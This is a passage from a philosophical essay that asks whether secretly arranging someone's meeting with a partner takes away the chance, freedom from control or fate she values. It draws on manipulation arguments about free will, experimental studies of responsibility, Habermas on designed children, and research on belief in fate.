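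Risk is easier to justify when failure is not so bad. If Ana would enjoy life without a partner, so that failure is worth 4 instead of 0, deliberate risk is worthwhile once k is above 6. A lonely person has more to lose and should want a more reliable plan, even if she loves uncertainty just as much.

All this concerns the chance that Ana meets nobody. If she only wants it to be true that she might have met someone else, the arranger's plan can be perfectly reliable. Suppose he draws from 100 equally good people, and the bonus depends on the probability of her meeting Ben in particular. If k is 20, her meeting is worth 10 + (20 × 0.99) = 29.8, and she was certain to have one as good. The arranger would be mistaken to give her a one in four chance of meeting nobody, since a longer list would have satisfied her.

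### Draws that are less open than they look

To leave an outcome open, the arranger has to be willing to accept a failed plan, even if he is tempted to try again. If Ana wants it to be true that she might have met nobody, a second attempt takes away some of the value the risk provided. With two attempts at 75 per cent, the probability of success rises to 1 − 0.25², or about 94 per cent, and the expected value falls from 11.25 to about 10.5.

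In the same way, a draw is less open if the arranger would override a result he disliked. Suppose the list has 100 names, but he would secretly redraw until one of five names came up. The draw is really among those five, so if Ben is one of them, his chance of being picked is one in five. If the arranger would accept no one else, he has secretly selected Ben. This is true even if Ben's name comes up first, because the probability depends on what the arranger would have done otherwise. In a similar case from Guillon, God might step in if a scientist's career depended on a Geiger counter reading, which would then only seem to be a matter of chance.

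Some overrides do less damage. If the arranger would reject only two people on the list, because they turned out to be violent, Ben's chance rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 98. Ana loses almost no openness and is much safer.

Overrides affect openness and coincidence differently. Koons describes a God who wants a certain event, starts a chancy process that might produce it, and intends to intervene only if the process fails. An arranger could do the same. Suppose Ana and Ben already use the same bookshop and have a 30 per cent chance of getting talking this month. The arranger plans to send the vouchers only if they don't. The probability that they meet sooner or later is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.95), or 96.5 per cent. If they get talking in the second week, the arranger has had no part in it, so the meeting is a coincidence. But they were never likely to miss each other. The arrangement can therefore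 satisfy Ana if she wants a coincidence, but not if she wants to have nearly missed him.

The arranger may also be able to foresee the result of a draw. Many computer programs calculate apparently random numbers from a starting number, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same results. Suppose the arranger runs the program privately, sees that a certain seed picks Ben, and then uses that seed for the official draw. He has done what Freddoso says God would be doing, and in his case it seems right to say that he chose Ben. If he instead used whatever seed the clock supplied and would have accepted any name, he didn't choose Ben, even if he worked out the result a second before the program did.

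But an arranger could foresee a result without settling it. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine a perfectly reliable oracle who says that a coin has an even chance of landing heads and also that it will land heads. A person who trusts the oracle should be certain of heads, even though the chance is still one half. With an oracle's help, an arranger could wait for a toss that he knew would bring Ben to the shop, and the toss would be as chancy as any other. Ana would have an open outcome, but the arranger would still have steered her to Ben. Real arrangers have no oracle and can foresee a draw only if something has already fixed the result, so in practice foresight is a good sign that the outcome is no longer open.

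A seed that nobody knows is a harder case, because the result is fixed once the clock has supplied the seed, even though no one can predict it. Bob would probably accept such a draw for the watch, because it doesn't favour his sibling. Someone who wants the outcome to have been undecided, and not only unpredictable, should ask when the seed was fixed. Chances change over time, as Stefánsson and Bradley note, so if the device picked Ben a week before the meeting, very little was still open when Ana left home. Even an unarranged meeting is almost certain once two people are walking towards the same shelf. A person who wants an open outcome therefore has to say how late it should have stayed open, and an arranger who wants to satisfy her should run the draw as late as he can.

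Finally, the world may be deterministic, so that its state at any time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Koons finds it reasonable to think that every event in such a world has a probability of one or zero. If so, no outcome has ever been open. Ana's wish then goes unmet in the unarranged meeting too, and an arranger takes no openness away from her.

Chance can also be understood less strictly, as the share of possible starting conditions that lead to an outcome. Physicists used probabilities long before quantum mechanics, when their laws were almost perfectly deterministic, and they could measure them this way. An ordinary coin toss has an even chance in this sense because about half the ways of tossing the coin produce heads. But the share becomes irrelevant if someone deliberately picks the starting conditions, as Pruss's skilled coin-flipper does.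 So even in a deterministic world, an ordinary draw can leave the outcome open in a way that hidden selection doesn't. Stefánsson and Bradley's argument can also survive, since they require only that chances guide belief as the Principal Principle says. Someone who accepts this sense of chance can still ask for an open outcome, but she may then have to explain why it matters that an agent, rather than nature, fixed the starting conditions.

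If the world isn't deterministic, a draw may be even better than an accident at keeping an outcome open. Guillon points out that quantum events are undetermined but mostly cancel out before they affect anything as large as a person, with exceptions such as Geiger counters. If he is right, rain and bus timetables could have settled an unarranged meeting days in advance, while an arranger who picked Ben with a Geiger counter on the morning of the meeting would have kept the outcome open until then. A woman who wanted only an open outcome should prefer his draw to the real accident. If she finds that ridiculous, she probably wants a coincidence, not just an open outcome.

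## Whether it matters that an agent, and not nature, fixed the outcome

When Ana compared pairs of cases, she turned out to want freedom from control, meaning that no other agent fixes the course of her life. Hidden selection seems to deny her that freedom. But the unarranged meeting also had causes she did not choose. Perhaps rain drove Ben indoors and a cancelled appointment gave Ana a free hour. She had no more say over the rain than over the vouchers, so why should she mind more when the cause is a person?

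Ana could answer that her wish is about people, so rain can't violate it. That is true, but it only restates the wish, and she still needs a reason to care whether an agent or nature brought her to Ben. If someone wished never to owe anything to a left-handed person, we would also ask why.

Philosophers have come closest to this question in the free will debate, when asking whether people are morally responsible for acts that someone else designed or manipulated them to perform. Ana's case doesn't involve blame, so some of their arguments may not apply to her.

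### Circumstances and minds

Most of the people in these philosophers' examples have had their reasoning altered or their whole lives designed. De Marco and Cyr describe several such cases in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In one by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning more selfish and, as they knew it would, leads him to kill a woman called White. In another, by Alfred Mele, psychologists replace the values of a gentle woman called Sally with a murderer's while she sleeps, and she kills a neighbour the next day. Many people think neither Plum nor Sally is responsible.

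Natalie is as gentle as Sally, but an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in much the same way as Sally's were changed. Anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse Natalie too. When something overwrites a person's values overnight, it seems to matter little whether an agent or a natural event did it.

The arranger in hidden selection did nothing like this to Ana. He brought her and Ben to the same shop and left them to react as they would. If he had drugged her coffee to make her more trusting, she would have a much more serious complaint. Part of that complaint would remain even if the drug had got into the coffee by accident, because her trust in Ben would not have been her own response to him.

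An arranger can also choose circumstances for their effect on someone's mind. If he knew which book Ana's grandmother used to read to her and left a copy at Ben's elbow, he would be relying on Ana to react in a particular way. But the reaction would still be hers, and she could have looked at the book and said nothing.

### Diana and Ernie

In Mele's best-known example, published in 2006, a goddess called Diana creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary. The universe is deterministic, and Diana knows its exact state and its laws. She creates the zygote because she has worked out that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who in thirty years will think carefully and decide to do something whose result she wants. Ernie grows up sane, well informed and self-controlled, and nobody ever coerces him or tampers with his mind.

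Mele bases the zygote argument on this story. Schlosser reports in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that many philosophers consider it the strongest argument of its kind.

1. Ernie is neither free nor responsible for anything he does, because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, Ernie's origin does not differ significantly from that of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
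3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise. Compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible in a deterministic universe, have to reject one of the premises.

We can construct a similar argument about Ana.

1. In hidden selection, Ana is not free from control, because causes she did not choose brought her to Ben.
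2. In the unarranged meeting, causes she did not choose also brought her to Ben.
3. So she is not free from control in the unarranged meeting either.

This argument fails because its first step misstates Ana's complaint. She objects that somebody steered her into the meeting, not that it had causes outside her. The replies to Mele help to decide whether her objection is sensible.

### What the designer's intention adds

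In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer starts with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who have Ernie after their contraception fails. Thirty years later, in a deterministic universe, Ernie does something after normal deliberation. Fischer, a compatibilist, is inclined to call him responsible. He then changes the parents' state of mind step by step, so that they want a child, then want a particular kind of child, and finally conceive Ernie so that he will do this very thing at thirty. Fischer thinks that none of this could affect Ernie's responsibility so many years later. If John and Mary's intentions make no difference, Diana's shouldn't either.

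Fischer gives a second example in which a random-number generator decides which of two women at a clinic will receive a zygote, and a mindless robot implants it. Replacing the robot with Diana, who has detailed plans for the child, does not seem to change the child's later responsibility. Fischer admits that a reader who starts with Diana's case may reach the opposite conclusion, and he calls the result a stalemate.

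His argument seems right about Ana's own conduct. If it was brave of her to speak to a stranger, it was just as brave whether a friend or the rain had brought him in. It is less clear that the argument applies to freedom from control. According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer later suggested that people who hesitate over manipulated agents are noticing a lack of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. Ana's wish is much closer to autonomy than to responsibility. She can agree with Fischer that Ernie deserves praise or blame for what he does and still be glad not to be in his position.

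According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks a person can be responsible even if someone designed the beginning of his life, but not if someone manipulates him directly, as the neuroscientists do with Plum.

Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks which part of Ernie's story makes him seem unfree, without taking a position on whether he is free. Kearns varies the story but keeps the universe deterministic. In one version, Diana miscalculates and Ernie lives a life she never planned. In another, he discovers her plan and carries it out because he is grateful to her. In a third, he discovers the plan and rebels. Kearns thinks that only someone already convinced that determinism rules out freedom would call Ernie unfree in these versions. So if Ernie seems unfree in the original, it is probably because Diana's hidden manipulation succeeded. In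 that case, Mele's argument cannot show that ordinary people in a deterministic universe are unfree, because nobody is manipulating them.

This helps Ana more than Fischer's argument does. The challenge was that if she minds the vouchers, she should mind the rain too. Kearns's examples suggest that people can object to a successful hidden plan without objecting to causes in general.

Kearns also describes a version of the case in which Ernie has a small chance of becoming incapacitated every few seconds but never does. Diana's plan could have failed at any moment, but if Ernie seemed unfree before, this risk hardly seems to free him. Similarly, an unreliable arranger leaves Ana's outcome more open, but when his plan succeeds she may still feel that he steered her.

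### One afternoon or a whole life

Schlosser thinks Diana's design makes a difference. To be sure of what Ernie will do in thirty years, she has to fit his zygote to every situation he will meet in that time. Nothing of the kind happens to ordinary people, even in a deterministic universe.

But arranging a single situation may not reduce a person's responsibility. Schlosser imagines Eduard, who was born and raised normally. Diana knows that in certain circumstances he will make a promise and break it, and she arranges those circumstances. Eduard seems just as responsible as he would be if the circumstances had come about by themselves, because he is the kind of man who breaks such promises.

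Schlosser calls such circumstances eliciting, since they only bring out a character that is already there. Formative circumstances, such as those in childhood, shape a person's character in ways the person is not responsible for. Transformative circumstances change a person who is partly responsible for the change. He thinks it would not matter if Diana arranged all the eliciting circumstances of Eduard's life, but that Eduard would not be free if she arranged all the formative and transformative ones too. In cases between these extremes, he says, whether Eduard is free depends on the details.

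The bookshop was an eliciting circumstance for the conversation, because Ana talks to strangers about books. It was also the start of a transformative circumstance, because living with Ben changed her. On Schlosser's view, one such arrangement would probably not make Ana unfree. But suppose she learns that the same friend secretly arranged all six turning points in her life, including her choice of city, her first job and meeting Ben. She would then have good reason to feel that he has been running her life, whereas arranging only the meeting with Ben would have influenced its course but hardly fixed it.

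If six friends had each arranged one turning point in Ana's life without knowing about the others, no single agent would have fixed its course. Ana might find this just as disturbing. If so, she wants not only that nobody run her life but that nobody steer her at all, and even one pair of vouchers violates that wish.

### An arranger who would try again

The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias distinguish Diana from ordinary causes for a different reason, and Torek gives a simple version of it in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*. Suppose Diana plans for Ernie to steal a wallet he finds in the street. An ordinary thief might miss the wallet if his sister rang with exciting news. Diana would have foreseen the call and made sure that Ernie's phone was off. Ernie would still steal the wallet in many circumstances that would have distracted the ordinary thief.

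Deery and Nahmias compare the causes of an act in two respects, which Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call reliability and stability. A cause is more reliable if, in fixed circumstances, a wider range of changes to it would predict what happens to the result. It is more stable if it predicts the result across a wider range of circumstances. The manipulator Diana's decision is as reliable a cause of the theft as the thief Ernie's, and much more stable, so they conclude that Diana, not Ernie, is the source of the theft. On their view, when nobody has manipulated the thief, his own decision is the source, even if the universe is deterministic.

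Ana can compare the rain with an arranger by how stable each would make her meeting with Ben. Suppose any one of ten small mishaps, such as a late bus or a headache, would have prevented the unarranged meeting. With vouchers valid all afternoon, they might still have met despite four of these mishaps. If an arranger had watched the shop and sent new vouchers every week until they met, none of the ten would have kept them from eventually meeting. Missing Ben one week would not make it rain again the next.

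An arranger can also adjust to a person's choices. Torek points out that Diana's control over the theft doesn't depend on how Ernie deliberates. If he were going to reason differently, she would have used some other motive to get the same result. Suppose Ana meets Ben and isn't interested. An arranger who accepts this has given her an opportunity, but one who finds out what put her off, coaches Ben and sends him back until she likes him has kept her refusal from affecting the outcome. Ana has a good reason to mind the second arranger more than the weather, because the weather doesn't adjust to her decisions.

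Deery and Nahmias's account is less convincing about responsibility. Tierney and Glick describe a mafia boss who hires an assassin. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause of the murder, since she can choose the day and the method, while the boss's decision is the more stable cause, since he can hire someone else if she fails. Neither cause is stronger in both respects, so the account seems to imply that neither person is responsible, which is absurd. Giving priority to stability doesn't solve the problem, because a pothole might be a more stable cause of a crash than a distracted driver who is still to blame for it.

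These objections are weaker when the question is control, because the boss has more control than the assassin over whether the victim dies, even if both are fully to blame. Tierney and Glick's criticism also helps Ana. If responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people have to divide between them, the arranger's part in the meeting does not reduce hers, and the discovery can still be her own.

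A human arranger doesn't have Diana's foresight. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that perfect prediction would be impossible in a world with laws like ours, even if determinism were true. So an arranger who wants to be nearly certain of the result has to keep watching and correcting. One who sends two vouchers and then leaves things alone has given up most of his control, even if he strongly hopes for a particular result.

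An arranger who plans to step in only if Ana and Ben don't meet by themselves is harder to classify. If they meet without his help, someone who objects only to being steered has no complaint, but someone who objects to another person having that much power over her still has one.

### When someone else's decision comes in between

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), Buckareff argues that Plum does not even act intentionally when he decides to kill White. He compares Plum with an example by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intention to move and decides to produce the nerve impulses that will carry it out. The movement matches the man's intention, but whether it happens is up to the neurophysiologist. Philosophers call this heteromesial deviance, which occurs when a person's intention leads to the matching behaviour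 through someone else's intentional action.

Plum intends to make up his mind, and the neuroscientists make sure he decides to commit murder. On Buckareff's account, a person acts intentionally only if he guides the process from the intention to its completion. Here the neuroscientists guide the process, so it is no longer Plum's own. Buckareff thinks it makes no difference whether the process is deterministic.

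Pereboom objects that news of the home team's loss can also make someone reason more selfishly, and nobody thinks that it stops him from acting. Buckareff replies that a man who hears the result is responding to something in the world, while Plum's thinking follows a course that other people intend and guarantee. That difference is real, but it does not obviously determine whether Plum acts at all. Buckareff relies on a theory in which adding another agent's powers to a process makes it a different kind of process. Someone who rejects the theory could say that Plum does act, but under other people's control.

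Either way, little of this applies to the vouchers. The arranger's plan came before Ana's decision to speak, not between the decision and the words. It would apply if he had watched her hesitate at the shelf and pressed a button that settled whether she spoke. She would then have lost both her own discovery and her freedom from control, though a bystander would have seen the same scene.

Buckareff accepts some outside help. If a device replaces damaged tissue in Plum's brain and lets him make decisions, the decisions are still his. The same is true if neuroscientists have pledged always to help him do what he wants, although they then share responsibility for what he does. They become manipulators when they guarantee a result they have chosen. Buckareff leaves open whether a similar argument works against designers like Diana, who act long before the decision.

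### What people say about designed agents

In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova tested ordinary people's judgments about stories like Ernie's. In his first main study, the 532 participants who passed the attention and comprehension checks read about Bill, who at thirty either killed his aunt for her money or used money he had inherited from her to found a homeless shelter. In some versions, a goddess had created him knowing for certain that he would do this. In others, she had created him knowing that it was 95 per cent likely. In the control version, she had nothing to do with his birth.

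Cova combined answers about responsibility, praise or blame, and desert into one score from −3 to 3. He also asked whether Bill had acted of his own free will. The table gives the averages for the goddess who was certain and for the control version.

| | The goddess created Bill | She did not create him |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the murder | 1.90 | 2.73 |
| Responsibility for the shelter | 1.66 | 1.82 |
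| Free will in the murder | 1.60 | 2.72 |
| Free will in founding the shelter | 1.34 | 2.27 |

Most participants held the designed Bill responsible. Among those who read that the goddess was certain, 88 per cent gave a responsibility score above zero. Her involvement lowered the score for the murder but made no significant difference for the shelter. Lowering her certainty to 95 per cent did not significantly change the responsibility scores, so determinism does not seem to explain the effect. Cova thinks this is because people find it easier to believe that good deeds come from someone's true self. He used this idea to predict the pattern, after finding a similar one in a pilot study with 391 participants.

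The second study used a milder act, in which Bill found a wallet containing $500 and either kept the money or returned it. Cova varied separately whether the goddess had created Bill and whether she could predict his actions with certainty. Among 1,111 participants, the combined responsibility score did not differ significantly between the four versions. He then asked 255 more people about a version with no goddess. They held Bill more responsible for keeping the money than participants had held the designed Bill (1.25 against 0.85), but not significantly more responsible for returning it.

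This study includes almost exactly the comparison Ana needs. In two of the versions, Bill was equally certain to return the wallet, but in one the goddess had created him and in the other she had only foreseen what he would do. Participants rated his free will at 1.74 in the first and 2.29 in the second, a significant difference. The difference was much smaller, and not significant, when he kept the money. Cova was interested in responsibility and did not discuss the free-will answers, so this result needs a study of its own. But it suggests that people can think someone less free because an agent produced the outcome, even when the outcome is good and equally certain either way.

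These results are little evidence of how much people would mind a single arranged meeting, because the goddess made Bill's whole nature and participants were judging a stranger. Nobody asked them whether they would rather be the Bill she designed or the one she didn't. Still, if people judge Ana as they judged Bill, they will give her full credit for talking to Ben but think she is a little less free.

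### Being the author of one's life

Sandel objected to the attitude of parents who choose a child's traits, while the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to how the choice affects the child's standing. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argues that people can see themselves as authoring their own lives, and as the equals of others, only if their beginnings were at nobody else's disposal. Parents who select genes to enhance a child make the child's life partly their own project. The child can never do the same to them, so the relationship remains unequal even after the child grows up.

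Genes do not determine what anyone will do, so a boy whose parents made him very tall can still refuse to play basketball. Habermas can accept this. The boy's complaint would be that he has to spend his life either carrying out his parents' plan or defying it, whereas a boy who is tall by chance only has to put up with strangers asking whether he plays.

It is harder to explain why choosing a child's genes should be worse than shaping the child through upbringing. Parents already shape their children through years of music practice or training in a sport, and some leave the child very little say. Habermas admits that the two lie on a continuum, but he argues that children can contest their upbringing. A teenager can quarrel with her parents about the violin, give it up and often undo much of what they did, but she can't contest their choice of her genes in this way.

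Design may also give a child more choices. A good memory is useful to a lawyer, a violinist and a nurse, so a child given one could hardly complain that her parents had chosen her career. Habermas's defenders can reply that someone with many options can still be living out another person's project. But a trait that serves almost any plan the child might form seems to belong to no one's project but her own.

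Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents may assume that the child would agree, as a doctor does when treating an unconscious patient. But this exception could permit most of what his rule forbids, since parents who choose a good memory for their child also mean well and expect her to agree.

The vouchers interfere with Ana much less than selecting her genes would have. She was an adult who already had a character, and she could have walked away from Ben that afternoon or left him later. But Ana can't quarrel with a friend about the vouchers if she doesn't know he sent them, so by Habermas's test, secrecy makes hidden selection more like a gene than like violin lessons. If the friend tells her after a year, she can object, forgive him or tell him never to do it again, and she regains some of the standing that Habermas wants to protect.

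Habermas's argument has the same difficulty as Ana's complaint about a secret she never discovers. If the harm lies in how designed people feel, it will vary, and some of them won't mind. If it lies in their standing, it doesn't depend on their feelings, but critics will ask why an unfelt loss of standing matters so much. Ana can avoid part of this difficulty because she only has to say what she wants for herself, while Habermas needs a reason that applies to everyone. It is reasonable to want one's life not to be someone else's project, and this wish has an obvious point, unlike the one about left-handed people.

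### Kindness and the power to say stop

Ana may have no complaint if the arranger was kind. She can test this by comparing two arrangers who sent the same vouchers on the same day, one who wanted her to be happy and one who had bet £50 that he could get her married. If she minds only the gambler, she objects to his motive. If she also minds the kind one, though less, part of her objection is to being steered at all.

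A kind arranger can still be pursuing a goal of his own. He may want Ana to be happy and have decided that she needs a husband, when she had planned to spend the next five years abroad. By Buckareff's distinction between helping and guaranteeing, a friend who knows that Ana wants a partner and arranges for her to meet someone she might like is closer to the neuroscientists who help Plum do what he wants. But if she also wants to find a partner without help, the friend is serving one of her aims by overriding another.

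Ana's power to stop the friend from arranging the meeting makes more difference. She can already refuse Ben, which protects her from an arranged marriage but not from an arranged meeting. To stop the arranging, she has to know that it may happen. In agreed selection she knows this, and she can change her mind at any time before the meeting. If the friend would have obeyed had she said "stop" in March, the meeting in April depended on her continued permission, even though he chose the man and the day.

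This is true even if Ana never uses the power. Suppose one friend would stop as soon as she asked, while another would promise to stop but carry on anyway. She asks neither of them, and both send the same vouchers. She is free from control in any sense worth having only with the first friend, because the second would have gone ahead whatever she said. Kearns's grateful Ernie is in a similar position to Ana with the first friend. He knows about Diana's plan and could reject it, so when he carries it out he is doing what he has decided to do.

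General permission may be enough. Ana could tell her friends that she doesn't mind being set up, or that they must never do it, without hearing about any particular plan. A friend who has never asked can only guess, and his guess is less reliable the more he wants to see her married.

A friend might arrange a meeting for a woman while sharing her aims and being willing to stop if she asked. If the woman still minds that the meeting was arranged, it is probably because she wanted a coincidence, not because she objects to being controlled.

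## When the person values fate

Unlike someone who values coincidence, someone who values fate wants the meeting to have been intended. Suppose Ana wants fate. She will be disappointed if Ben was in the bookshop only because of the rain. But she probably wouldn't call the meeting fate if she found out that someone had used vouchers to arrange it, even though the arranger did mean her to meet Ben.

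### Fate as a chain of causes

Rescher uses "fate" for the conditions a person is born into. Boethius used it in a stronger sense. In *On Fate*, Aquinas quotes his definition of fate as a disposition in changeable things "by which Providence connects each one with its proper order". Aquinas explains that God's plan is called providence as it exists in God, and fate as it exists in the causes through which God works. Boethius's list of such causes includes nature, the stars, angels and demons, so a friend who arranges an outcome with two vouchers could also be one.

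On this definition, the arranger may carry out fate, but he doesn't create it. Aquinas thought that everything that happens through created causes is subject to fate, so the unarranged meeting would be fated too. Only what God does directly, such as creating the world, is not subject to fate. If God had miraculously placed Ben beside Ana, their meeting would have been providential but not, strictly, fated.

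Ana may find this too generous. If her marriage was fated only in the way that losing her umbrella was, fate doesn't make it special. She probably wants the larger order to have had an important place for her and Ben.

### A god, an aunt and an experimenter

The arranger might be God, who prompts Ana and Ben to visit the shop. It might be Ana's aunt, who sends them vouchers because she thinks they would be happy together. Or it might be a stranger who sends vouchers to 500 pairs of people, including Ana and Ben, to find out whether a shared taste in novels makes people fall in love.

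Each of these arrangers intends the meeting, so if only God's version counts as fate, fate requires more than intention. A plan larger than the event isn't enough either, because the experimenter has one. His plan is much larger than the aunt's, but Ana would probably rather hear that she owed her marriage to her aunt.

Nozick's discussion of God's plan in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) helps explain why. Many people think their lives would have meaning if they had a role in such a plan, and Nozick asked whether any role would do. According to Lacey's *The meaning of life* (2001), Nozick doubted that people would be satisfied with a role as trivial as fixing a leaky tap, or with existing as food for passing space travellers, even important ones. According to Moncavo's *Buscando conexões* (2023), he thought people want an important role that involves things they value about themselves.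 Feeding the travellers might be important, but it wouldn't involve anything people are proud of.

The experimenter's plan fails in the same way. Even if his results helped millions of lonely people, all he needed from Ana was her address and her taste in novels. The aunt's plan is small, but she chose Ben because he would enjoy Ana's curiosity and humor.

A fitting role is still not enough, because the plan itself has to be worth belonging to. Nozick didn't think God's purposes could give our lives meaning simply because God made us. If a child in another universe had built ours as a toy, the child's purposes wouldn't give our lives meaning. Scientists who created short-lived animals in a laboratory would be like gods to them, but he thought it would be unbearably poignant if the cleverest animal began to worship an absent scientist. And if God's purposes give meaning because they are good,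 their goodness matters rather than who assigned them, so a kind aunt's purpose might serve as well.

Nozick also told a fable in which God finds his own existence pointless and gives his creatures a purpose so that he will have one himself. An aunt could make matches for the same reason. If she only wanted to give somebody a destiny, any couple would have done, and Ana has little reason to feel that the plan was about her.

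Having a purpose assigned by someone else can be degrading. *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?* (Metz, 2000) discusses Kurt Baier's example of a guest at a garden party who asks a man in livery what his purpose is. The question is insulting because it treats the man as a tool. Metz replies that God could assign people a purpose respectfully, for instance by asking them to use their free will morally, without coercing, exploiting or deceiving them. A secret experiment doesn't meet this standard. The aunt's secrecy also counts against her. Baier's objection implies that her kindness doesn't excuse her, because serving someone's interests without their agreement is paternalistic. She would do better to ask Ana first, as in agreed selection.

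In *The Meanings of Life*, Schmidtz (2001) points out that a cow on a factory farm also has a purpose that somebody else gave it. He thinks people want a purpose they can embrace as their own, but that would be real even if they didn't embrace it. Ana can embrace her aunt's purpose, which was real before she knew of it. So the purpose fits Schmidtz's description, and the aunt also gives Ana a fitting role and means her well.

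But it still sounds wrong to say that Ana's aunt supplied fate. Once Ana knows about the vouchers, she can ask whether her aunt was meant to think of Ben, just as she used to ask whether it was meant to rain. Nozick's general explanation is that we can imagine a boundary around any undertaking, however large, and ask from outside what it is for. He did this even with a messiah, asking how much it matters what happens to the inhabitants of one planet of a minor star. He thought that only something without limits would end such questions. Ana's aunt has limits, so her plan can be at most part of the larger order that Ana hoped for.

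Nozick thought people could also find meaning by connecting with things that are valuable in themselves, so he did not conclude that limited lives are meaningless. Moncavo objects that we can ask the same question about those things, since they are limited too. If Nozick was right, however, Ana's marriage can be meaningful without being fated, which may console her but doesn't satisfy her wish for fate.

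### Whether people see an agent behind fate

Perhaps no one has to decide a person's fate. In religions that teach karma, which have over 1.5 billion followers according to *Belief in Karma*, people's deeds shape what later happens to them. In some versions, not even a god can interfere. *Deity and Destiny*, by Young, Morris and colleagues, retells a folk tale in which the goddess Lakshmi asks her husband Vishnu to help a beggar. Vishnu says it would be futile because the man has done nothing to deserve it, but he leaves some money under a tree, and the beggar can't see it. If Ana believes in this kind of fate, she needn't worry that the vouchers replaced it, because they could not have worked unless she was destined to meet Ben.

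An impersonal order can still give us an unattractive role. *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of a universe whose plan is for humans to feed a more rational species that will succeed them. Having that role would not by itself add meaning to anyone's life. So Nozick's requirement that the role be fitting applies to an impersonal order as well as to God.

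Psychologists have found that people believe in both kinds of fate. Young and colleagues asked 48 American Christians and 33 Indian Hindus to describe an event from more than five years ago that could have turned out differently. The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much God or a higher power had guided the event and how much a destiny fixed before this lifetime had influenced it.

| | God or a higher power | Destiny |
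|---|---|---|
| American Christians | 4.12 | 3.73 |
| Indian Hindus | 3.36 | 3.73 |

The groups differed significantly in the relative weight they gave God and destiny, but the Christians' preference for God was only marginally significant. It was stronger among the more religious Christians. More surprisingly, the Christians gave destiny the same average rating as the Hindus, although the question described it as fixed before this lifetime. The groups also differed in other ways. The Indians were students with an average age under 18, nearly all women, and less religious than the Americans.

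In a second study, Young and colleagues surveyed 57 people outside a Hindu temple and 64 outside a church in New York. The participants read about a woman knocked down by a hit-and-run driver. In one version, she had hit a boy with her bicycle as a child and ridden away. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Christians rated karma as an explanation at 2.97 when they knew about the boy and 1.42 when they didn't. Among the Hindus, the relative weight given to karma and chance as explanations did not depend significantly on the earlier misdeed, perhaps because she could have done something wrong in a previous life. The study was about misfortune, but similar reasoning might apply to Ana's meeting with Ben. If she thinks fate gives people what they deserve, she would have to have earned the meeting for it to be meant to happen.

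Many people who don't believe in God also believe in fate. *Why did this happen to me?* (Banerjee and Bloom, 2014) reports three studies that tested whether belief in fate comes from a general tendency to see the world in terms of agency and design. People who were better at working out what others think and want were more likely to believe in fate and to see purposes behind events in their own lives. According to Deseret News' *When it comes to fate even non believers believe* (2014), majorities of both the religious participants and the atheists supported the idea of fate.

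Patheos' *Do even atheists see a purpose behind random life events?* (2013) reports that Bethany Heywood and Jesse Bering interviewed 68 atheists and theists. Half of the 34 atheists saw a purpose behind at least one important event in their lives, though they didn't name a god. Nine more admitted they felt torn. ProSocial World's *Meant to be* quotes one participant who had lost a job that day and caught themselves thinking that this might be meant to happen, despite not believing in fate.

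Heywood and Bering also compared 34 atheists with 27 people with Asperger's syndrome, according to Scientific American's *People with Asperger's less likely to see purpose behind the events*. The atheists more often insisted that there was no reason and that things just happen. The researchers took this as a sign that the atheists had thought of a purpose and then rejected it. But atheists may also say such things because they are used to arguing with believers. Overall, the evidence suggests that people think about fate much as they think about other minds, even when they don't believe a mind is responsible.

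People can also see an outcome as fated without seeing a purpose in it. *It Was Meant to Happen* (Norenzayan and Lee, 2010) compared cultural groups in four studies and found that Canadians of East Asian descent were more inclined to fatalism than those of European descent, and Christians more than the nonreligious. Patheos' *Bound to happen (especially if you're an Asian Christian)* (2010) explains that the two effects add up. The Christians' fatalism was tied to God, while the East Asian Canadians tended to think that an outcome has many complex causes and could have come about in many ways, which makes it seem inevitable. Getting people to think about the butterfly effect, in which a tiny event has huge consequences, also made them more fatalistic. This is logically odd, because if tiny events matter so much, Ana could easily have missed Ben.

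### When belief in fate comes from something else

A person may say that something was meant to be without particularly valuing fate. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Faced With a Hard Decision, People Tend to Blame Fate* describes how researchers at Duke University proposed that people shift responsibility to fate when a decision is hard. If Ana began to talk about fate when she was unsure whether to marry Ben, she may have wanted reassurance, which a friend could have given her by saying that she and Ben were well suited.

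In two experiments, Burrus and Roese (2006) found that people were more likely to attribute events to fate when the events were long past than when they were recent, and when they thought about why they had pursued a goal than when they thought about how. So Ana may call the meeting luck in the first year and fate in the tenth, even though she has learned nothing new about it. An arranger who wants to know what she values should not rely on how she describes the meeting years later.

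He should also be careful about giving her signs. Norenzayan and Lee note that people often see important and improbable events as meant to happen. Daston (2008) observes in *Life, chance & life chances* that in societies used to thinking in probabilities, people wonder less about the meaning of a misfortune the more probable it was. An arranger can exploit this by making a planned event look improbable. Suppose Ana meets Ben holding the book her grandmother used to read to her. If she thinks the odds against this were 10,000 to one, she may well conclude that it was fate. But if the arranger put the book in his hand, she was almost certain to see it there whether or not fate exists, so it is no evidence of fate.

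When she learns the truth, she loses her reason to believe in fate, but fate may still have played a part in the meeting. No discovery about the vouchers can rule out a larger order behind them, so every version of the meeting has the same uncertain entry for fate, and the arranger can't improve it. If she had wanted a coincidence instead, the arranger's plan would have kept her from getting one.

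### Wanting both chance and fate

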